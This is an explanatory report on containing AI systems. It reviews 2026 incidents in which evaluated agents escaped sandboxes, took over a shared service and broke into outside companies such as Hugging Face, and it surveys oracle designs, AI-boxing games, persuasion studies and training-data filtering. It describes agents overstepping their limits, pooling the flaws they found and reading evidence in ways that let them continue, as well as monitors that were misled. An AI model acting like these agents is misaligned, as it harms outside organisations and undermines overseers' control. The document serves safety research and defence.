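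On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it became unavailable. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and withdrew the shared login from new work. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again through a different flaw. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of its response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents, and accepts that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

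Even the alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. Three days earlier, Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in without knowing who was behind it. The companies linked the break-in to the agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation.

In Anthropic's case, neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion. AISI, the quickest of the three, began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had ended every run within an hour. However, the alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself that could have blocked an action as it happened.

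### The repairs and what they cost

OpenAI stopped the evaluation, began rebuilding the compromised systems and removed the package service from that research environment. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

OpenAI's longer-term plan is to prevent any single fault from opening a way out. High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine, with network controls around the sandbox and a second, independent set around the whole cluster. Other technical controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also hardening or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and developing tools that use its own models to look for gaps. The two network layers should be less likely to fail from the same cause, provided that no shared login, settings file or administrator controls both.

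These changes delayed research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. Training reportedly restarted in October without internet access.

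OpenAI's new controls also reportedly include a system called Control Room, which can stop work within 35 seconds and fails closed, meaning the work stops if the control itself breaks down. By comparison, agents spent 11 days on the internet in July. But a fast stop helps only after a person or a detector has decided to use it. On 27 June, the staff on call received an alert and let the run continue.

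Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since hardened its test environments, extended its monitoring, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual filters.

AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reported that AISI had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its work. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI also checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

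Even with the repairs, an evaluation without internet access may underestimate a model that would have it in real use, while one with full access puts outsiders at risk. AISI's answer is to allow only selected connections, which preserves some realism but depends on choosing them well.

In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It covers tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests in which the usual safeguards are reduced. It does not cover agents in ordinary commercial use. The guidance advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent might misuse its access, limit permissions, issue short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke, and rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. The Anthropic case illustrates why, because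 the prompt described isolation that did not exist.

### The case for ordinary carelessness

Much of what went wrong came from common security mistakes. A supplier and a customer misunderstood each other, many programs shared one login, and staff dismissed an alarm. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have occurred if the test machines had been isolated as intended. According to Scientific American, a testing error at Meta also gave a model internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company.

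Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. He thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. This fits Anthropic, which found its incidents months late, and largely fits AISI. It fits OpenAI less well, because monitoring there raised alarms but people misjudged them. The remedies for both kinds of failure are well known and fairly cheap.

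Routine precautions also limited the damage. The registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package, and the maintainer's review kept the malicious code out of the open-source project.

Carelessness gave the agents a way out, but it does not explain why they used it to break into a stranger's company. Most people who found an open connection during an exercise would not do that.

### The case for misalignment

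Anthropic at first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The reasoning the models wrote as they worked had mostly described the systems they encountered as parts of a simulation. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and said it had put too much weight on the beliefs stated in that reasoning.

Experiments on Mythos 5 had changed Anthropic's view. Researchers edited the evidence in front of the model and restarted it from points partway through the original run. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of the model individual results from the run without the preceding history, and those copies were much more likely to recognise that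 the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that it was reckless about causing harm.

The evidence on the other two models is mixed. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was a real company, but it never stopped for that reason. It went ahead significantly less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself, which Anthropic originally presented as encouraging, but it continued in most of the reruns.

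The AISI case supports this explanation more directly, because no barrier failed. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible within the rules, but others had everything they needed and still broke the rules. AISI cannot yet say when the agents recognised that they were acting on the real world. Its October follow-up is titled *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

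OpenAI, too, calls its agents' behaviour misaligned, and found it strongly linked to tasks that the agents could not solve. The 198 tasks that no model had ever answered correctly made up 22% of the evaluation's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to take part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and the model's training had sometimes rewarded agents for going out of bounds.

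OpenAI had already met this problem elsewhere. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, described a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring access for a limited group.

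One result suggests that this behaviour depends heavily on a model's instructions and surrounding software. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside the scope of its exercise. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production set-up could reduce the rate to less than 1% of that seen with the simpler instructions the company uses to evaluate research models.

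This result supports the view that the danger came largely from how the testers had configured the models, and it is evidence against treating the July behaviour as typical of a commercial service. But it is OpenAI's own early finding, and the company's report attributes it to the ChatGPT set-up in one place and to the set-up of Codex, its coding agent, in another. The reduction was also measured on only one test, built after the event, and may not carry over to situations that nobody has thought to test.

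Better alignment has helped, but not enough to make barriers unnecessary. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

Misalignment can also weaken the monitoring meant to compensate for it. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's account led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions during a run reliably caught the same kind of behaviour.

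### Does isolation weaken as models improve?

OpenAI's case is the main evidence that capable agents can get past isolation. The agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. When OpenAI closed one route in early July, agents were using another within days. They also shared what they found, so a discovery in one run could help agents in others. A barrier that would stop any one agent may not stop hundreds that pool their results. The September incident occurred after OpenAI had begun tightening its network controls, which suggests that the problem was not confined to one badly chosen service.

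OpenAI advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that the attention of a few people limits its pace. AISI similarly judges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks, and that these risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development.

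Some of AISI's other work is consistent with this. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The September result is about model behaviour, not the strength of barriers, but more frequent attacks would mean that barriers have more attempts to withstand.

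The other two cases provide much weaker evidence about the strength of isolation. Anthropic's agents had an open connection and used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. AISI's agents explored their sandbox, but none tried to break out of it. Even OpenAI's environment contained a shared service that could reach the internet. A stricter design would have left that service out, so this one failure cannot show how well such a design would perform.

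A fair test would put weaker and stronger models behind the same barrier and count the escapes. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it described as the first benchmark to measure this systematically. OpenAI's new architecture assumes that agents may take over any single program, service or machine, and aims to leave few or no ways out even if they take over a whole cluster.

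## How much harm does a narrow output channel prevent?

Even a perfectly isolated AI system could affect the world through its answers. The best-known proposal for limiting this remaining channel is the oracle, an AI system that may only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined it in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). A hospital might ask an oracle which of two drugs to test first, and the staff would still order the drugs, run the trial and treat the patients.

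"Thinking Inside the Box" (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers precautions such as giving the machine no control of equipment, limiting what people exchange with it and resetting its memory at intervals. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed several levels of restriction on an AI's answers. The strictest level allows no communication at all, intermediate levels allow yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list, and the loosest allows free text. He also proposed asking only "safe" questions, which people could eventually answer without the AI. For example, scientists with two equally promising ten-year research plans could carry out both in twenty years, so they ask the AI only which to try first. At worst, they start with the wrong plan, which could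 have happened anyway. Yampolskiy claimed only that such a protocol might delay harm while people benefited from the AI.

### What the bits measure

One bit distinguishes two possible messages, such as "yes" and "no". Each further bit doubles the number, so ten bits distinguish 1,024 messages and *b* bits distinguish 2ᵇ. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry up to 1,000 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per character, so those answers could convey about as much as a 175-word paragraph. An operator who wants to limit the information a system releases must therefore count all its answers together.

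The count of possible outputs must also include anything else the reader can observe, such as timing. If an oracle can answer "yes" or "no" at any second within a minute, it has 120 distinguishable outputs, or almost seven bits per answer. A thousand such answers could carry nearly 7,000 bits. Lampson's masking addresses the timing problem, because ordinary software can hold each answer and release it at a fixed time.

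A limit on the number of bits a system can output restricts how precisely it can steer its readers. A single yes-or-no answer could not identify one particular plan out of a million for people to adopt. Twenty answers could, since 2²⁰ is just over a million, provided that the readers' questions gave the answers the right meaning.

The number of bits in a message is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. If an officer has decided to bomb any building the system classifies as military, one bit is enough to trigger a strike. The harm depends on what readers have decided to do in response to each answer, so a narrow channel gives little protection when an answer leads directly to a dangerous action.

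### A reward for hidden answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that would be safe even if the oracle were arbitrarily intelligent. They assumed that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. In this model, an ordinary reward-maximising oracle always gives such an answer.

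Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reason to give it. A chance event decides whether anyone will see each answer:

1. Usually people do see it. The oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do they read the answer.
2. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic judge waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and pays a reward for accuracy.

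The oracle receives no reward when anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. It does best by writing each answer as if nobody will see it.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity the oracle must estimate, and *I* is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise. *S* is a "proper scoring rule", meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose next year's flood damage will be £10 million or £20 million with equal probability. An answer of 15 scores −25 either way, whereas an answer of 20 scores −100 or 0, an average of −50. The oracle therefore does better by reporting the average, 15.

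The counterfactual oracle design also deals with self-fulfilling prophecies. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle rewarded for accurate predictions may phrase an answer so that it causes the predicted outcome. People who ask about future dangers want a warning that lets them prevent the danger. The counterfactual oracle provides one by forecasting what would happen if nobody heard the warning.

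Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if nobody saw the prediction, or 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit if the prediction was public. A company that would have earned 6 without a public prediction therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw its predictions, but its error on public predictions never fell to zero. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5.

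The main drawback is that the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the system hides one answer in 100, collecting 10,000 graded answers takes about a million questions. At 1,000 questions a day, that would take more than two and a half years. Hiding half the answers would reduce the total to 20,000 questions, but users would get only the other half.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. Real users would see every answer, but the design would depend on how well the oracle models a world in which nobody reads its answers.

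The automatic judge also limits what people can ask. If they ask whether a treatment works, somebody must test the treatment and give the judge the result whenever the system hides the answer. They must not put the same question to a second oracle before the judge has the result, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. The judge must also be impossible to manipulate.

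A comment in the online discussion *Oracle paper* questions whether the shutdown removes every reason to misbehave. An oracle might treat its own choice as evidence of what similar oracles have already done. If it gives a dangerous answer, oracles that reason the same way have probably given one too, and their answers may already have led someone to free it before it shuts down. This worry applies only to a system that acts on such evidence even though its choice cannot cause those earlier answers. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would do so, so the guarantee is less firm than the simple model suggests.

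### A fixed list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, makes dangerous answers unavailable by requiring the oracle to choose from a list of answers that the operators know or strongly believe to be safe. The list might contain only "yes" and "no". To allow more expressive answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. If they are unsure of that length, they may have to accept a much smaller list than they would like.

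People see every answer here, so the operators can base the reward on what happens afterwards. Suppose the oracle must say which of five companies' shares will do best next week. It earns a reward of 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if it comes second, and so on down to 0 for last place. The operators can also reward success they cannot define in advance. To find a good research project, they could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then judge how much better the oracle's project turned out.

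This design does not prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, because naming a company may make investors buy its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the best after people hear it. The worst questions are those in which the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

Answers that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. In one example, the operators trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 approved messages, but together they choose from 1,024 combinations that nobody has approved. This is safe if the operators can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could supply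 half of a dangerous message. A single oracle that optimized for its total reward over many questions could also spread a dangerous message across its answers, so each reward must depend on one answer alone.

The counterfactual oracle and the oracle restricted to a fixed list of answers both assume that the system maximises exactly the reward its designers specified, one question at a time. Training does not guarantee this, and the system might learn a different goal. The counterfactual oracle would then lose its protection, because it does not limit what an answer may contain. A fixed list would still restrict each answer, whatever the system's goal.

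### An episode that ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, allowed an agent to write fairly freely but limited when its words could affect the outside world. Their agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Their argument has four steps:

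1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. While the door is closed, no information can leave the room.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first, and any remaining steps earn nothing.
4. By the time the agent's words can affect the outside world, its rewards for that episode are already fixed.

The agent therefore has no use for power outside the room. The operator has to be there because no program can yet score tasks such as proposing a good research agenda, not as a safeguard. The argument also doesn't depend on the agent being unaware of the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which uses the same room, accepts that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that an outside world exists.

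However, the agent must also learn from experience that influencing anything outside is useless. Cohen and colleagues describe two beliefs that could fit its experience equally well. The agent might believe that its reward is the number the operator gives, or that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. In the second case, it could have a reason to influence what the operator does after leaving, because someone might later alter the memory.

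The proposed solution makes the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs 20 extra units starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have. A model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory, so the agent should come to prefer models in which the outside world does not change until the door opens.

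Their theorem says that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually plan only with "benign" models. In a benign model, the agent's rewards do not depend on its effects outside the room during that episode. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's set of possible models includes a true description of the world.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
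- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- The sealed room really does keep information in.

Under the first assumption, the agent would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives, so it is impossible to build as specified. Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the second assumption from a public leaderboard of learning programs, where the better performers used more memory in larger environments. They present this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. The theorem also shows only that the agent eventually becomes safe, without specifying how many episodes that takes.

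The room also doesn't make the answers correct. The operator can reward only what seems good, so the agent has a reason to be convincing, but it has to be right only where the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues regard this kind of deception as a fault that people could find and correct, for instance by using the next episode to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal. This is reasonable for a research idea that experts can study at leisure, but less so for a medical treatment that persuades its first reviewers and then harms patients. The theorem shows that the agent would gain nothing from the harm, but not that the treatment is safe.

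### The reader as part of the channel

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement was intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He had little doubt that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a person who spends one minute reading an answer gives the system nearly two years of its own time to prepare the next one.

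Extra time helps the system choose among its allowed outputs but does not add to them, so an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" still has only two possible answers after two years of thought. Vinge's argument is therefore much stronger against free-text advice than against a short list of answers.

The philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), in which people would develop AI inside a simulated world and study it there before letting it affect the real one. If the simulation were "leakproof", no information could pass between the two. But Chalmers pointed out that a perfectly leakproof system would be pointless, because people must observe it to gain anything from it, and observing it lets out information that may change what they do.

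Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, tried to test the human part of the channel with a game. Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* describes the rules. Two people talk by text chat, one playing a confined AI and the other a gatekeeper who can release it. The AI player wins by persuading the gatekeeper to do so within a set time. Otherwise, the gatekeeper wins.

Yudkowsky played five games against gatekeepers who had approached him and agreed to listen for at least two hours. Justin Corwin played 26, with no time limit, against people he had approached. Both won many of their games but not all. Yudkowsky has not published the transcripts of his games.

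The games show that conversation alone can change the minds of some people who intend to refuse. We cannot estimate from them how often trained staff would give in, because the sample is small, the players were not chosen at random, and outsiders cannot examine Yudkowsky's games to see what changed the gatekeepers' minds. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing dangerous would escape, which may have made them more willing to give in. On the other hand, humans played the AI, and a more persuasive AI might succeed more often.

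One remedy is to give the reader no way to release the system. Yampolskiy recommended that only simple programs without the ability to release it should supervise it. But simple programs have faults too, and someone must eventually read the system's answers if they are to be useful, and that person can still follow bad advice.

### How persuasive a text channel can be

There is now much better evidence about human readers, although it does not concern releasing an AI from a box. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

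In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. Conversations in the main experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

Many of the human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also had about eight hours of paid preparation and chose the policy statements they expected to argue best.

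| Human persuaders | Shift in views compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive. In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader was more persuasive than the AI was on average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

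The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The experiments also directly tested a narrower channel. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the elite debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

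This result supports the case for narrow channels, but it also shows that considerable influence can pass through one. The restriction shortened the AI's messages by about 80%, yet the AI's effect on people's views fell by only about 30%, from roughly 14 points to 10. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The experiment changed the length and speed of messages together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

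Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage largely to the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the restriction and about 12 with it. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. An oracle's readers may therefore be least able to protect themselves when its answers are long and full of factual claims.

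In follow-up surveys five to ten months later, the AI's effect on views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is a serious limitation for a government hoping to change public opinion, but it matters less for a confined system, which has to persuade an operator only until the operator makes the decision.

The participants were online volunteers discussing policy, and none had a rule to enforce. Moving someone ten points along a scale is much easier than getting a trained operator to break a security procedure. The maintainer who refused malicious code during AISI's July tests shows that people can resist pressure from an agent.

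### Can an answer be useful and safe?

An answer has practical value only if it might change what somebody does. If a hospital will test drug A first regardless of the oracle's answer, the answer cannot harm patients, but the hospital has no reason to ask. If the hospital might test drug B instead because of the answer, the answer may save patients or hurt them. Narrowing the channel therefore tends to reduce the benefit along with the danger. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the danger more than the benefit.

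One way to limit how much an oracle can steer its readers is to ask for answers that people can check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anybody can confirm that 89 × 97 gives the right result. Only one pair of primes passes this test, so the oracle can only choose whether to give the correct answer. The same is true of numbers with hundreds of digits. Even a long answer can therefore leave the oracle almost no room to steer its readers, provided that an independent check rejects every other answer.

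Mathematical proofs are slightly harder, because a theorem usually has many valid proofs and the system could choose among them. A simple checker can prevent this by hiding the proof and reporting only whether it is valid. But most important questions have no quick check. A drug company can confirm that a proposed molecule has the right structure, but it needs a clinical trial to find out whether the drug works.

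When operators cannot check an oracle's answer, they might compare it with the answers of other oracles. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them agreed. This would catch an error that only one of them made. It would catch far fewer errors if the oracles had learned from mostly the same data, because they could then make the same mistakes. Oracles with similar goals may also give the same manipulative answer.

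In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers instead of a general-purpose agent. He recognised that an oracle might still try to escape, perhaps to gain more computing power or to control which questions it received. His argument is that an oracle is safer than an agent, because a person has the chance to reject an oracle's bad advice, whereas an agent can act before anyone has looked.

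In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and estimate how likely each one was. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

For example, suppose one theory has a 70% probability and implies a 10% risk of complications from a treatment, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 50% risk. The system would combine the two estimates and report a risk of 22% (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5). A system that relied only on the likelier theory would report 10% and might make the treatment look safer than the evidence justified.

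Bengio and colleagues also suggested using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The output would be a single number, which is a very narrow channel, but an estimate that was too low could still let a dangerous action through.

Their proposal is mainly a form of alignment, because it tries to remove any motive for manipulation. If it worked, people could safely accept much longer answers than a fixed list allows. But the 2025 paper is a research plan, and developers would still have to show that a system trained to explain the world had not acquired goals during training.

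Someone could also turn even a successful Scientist AI into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some aim and then carries out that action. Companies would have a commercial reason to write such a program, since customers often want a task done and not just explained.

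## What is gained by limiting what a system learns and sees?

Developers can limit what goes into an AI system as well as what comes out. They can leave material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They can withhold documents, search results or user details while the system is working. They can also hide how they score its work. The chemistry service's developers, for example, might exclude papers on toxic agents from its training data, remove a student's name from a question, and keep the testers' marking scheme hidden from the system.

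### Input boxing

Input boxing means containing a system by limiting what it can find out. The argument for it is that manipulation requires knowledge. To talk a guard into opening a door, a system needs to know that guards exist, what language this guard reads and what might change his mind. A system that has learned only about crystal structures and sees only more of them lacks this knowledge, however well it reasons.

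Supporters of input boxing also argue that bringing about a particular event in the outside world, such as an escape, requires some minimum number of bits of information about that world. A system that always has less than the minimum cannot cause the event, however intelligent it is. A result in control theory by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd gives this argument some support. They showed that each bit a controller gathers about a physical system lets it reduce the system's disorder by at most one bit more than it could without observing it.

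John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, gives a counterexample in which a short password unlocks a long message, so a few bits can be worth far more than their number suggests. The password helps only if the system can then read the message, which an input box would prevent. But the box has to stay sealed for as long as the system runs, and even a camera meant to show only written instructions might pick up vibrations from nearby voices.

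A system can also infer much from indirect evidence, as in Bostrom's example of the peptides. Rathi and Radford (2026) cite a real case in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The language model GPT-2 learned from English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase, and researchers could later get some basic French out of it. Nearly all text is evidence about people, because people wrote it, and a language model needs billions of words to work at all. Strict input boxing is therefore not feasible for a language model.

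It would also make the system much less useful. A model that knew nothing about people could not write to a patient or judge which side effects matter. Even text that looks worthless may help a model learn. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters that keep only high-quality text, one of which kept about 2% of the original collection. With a large enough model and enough training, the unfiltered collection gave better results. These filters removed low-quality text rather than dangerous text, and a filter for one dangerous subject can remove far less.

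Milder forms of input boxing keep more of the benefit but give up the guarantee. A system that could act only on day-old information would be a poor stock trader but could still help a historian. Researchers have worked mostly on another mild form, which removes only one dangerous subject from the training data.

### Hiding the score

Blinding means withholding particular facts about a system's situation from it. Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a system would have more difficulty exploiting its reward if it could not see how the reward was calculated. For example, a program that writes code may, if it can read the tests its code must pass, write something that passes those tests and does nothing else, which is harder to do when the tests are hidden.

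However, reinforcement learning has to use the score, and the score carries information about the rule behind it. If longer answers keep scoring higher, training will make the answers longer, even though nobody showed the model the rule. Blinding also needs a barrier that keeps the system from obtaining the withheld information. OpenAI's agents did not have the solutions to their exercises, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for them.

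Researchers have proposed extending blinding to the training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI system could deceive people or cheat on its reward. Rathi and Radford suggest something similar for papers on how researchers monitor models and set traps for them. Neither paper tests its proposal, though both report experiments on removing scientific knowledge.

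### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material relevant to biological weapons. To avoid handling dangerous information, they used as a proxy biology that is related to the threat but fairly harmless in itself.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, including about 92% of those in the main stage of training. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts, then checked whether the others were really about the subject, so an article that merely mentioned pathogens could be kept. The filtering used less than 1% of the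 computing power used for training.

The stronger version of the filter left out the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of those in the main stage of training. The weaker version used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed about 5% of documents, compared with more than 9% for the stronger version.

A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the standard test of this material, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, though they warn that removing so much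 text may have effects that standard tests miss.

The experiment focused on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. At most a few hundred steps of further training had undone earlier safeguards. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid a rival safeguard but did not affect the filtered models.

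Ten thousand steps is still not much training, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing would cost less than $100. Finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle. The proxy documents and the accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. Filtering should therefore do more to stop an amateur than a well-staffed laboratory, which could assemble the text itself.

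### When the missing information is in the prompt

The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer, even though they had not learned certain facts in training. An agent with a search tool might find such passages, so a developer who filters the training data also has to control what the system sees while it works. This control has other uses, such as keeping out hostile instructions.

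O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a passage can read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring when the person is an amateur, who may need help understanding the passage and connecting it with others.

They also tested circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It largely prevented the models from using the supplied passages, so it compensates for a weakness of filtering. Neither safeguard held up, even combined with the other, when they trained the model further and also supplied the passages.

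A filtered model can still use information supplied to it, which can be an advantage for a company that keeps the model on its own servers. The company could connect the model to a database of the filtered-out material for vetted researchers and withhold that material from everyone else.

### Other experiments on filtering

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models with and without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing the material lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose showed no significant loss.

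This is evidence that a filter can be selective, but neither model had much knowledge of the subject. Surprisingly, the classifier that was best at sorting artificial test documents did not help on real ones. When the team used it as a second check, the filtered model scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered one.

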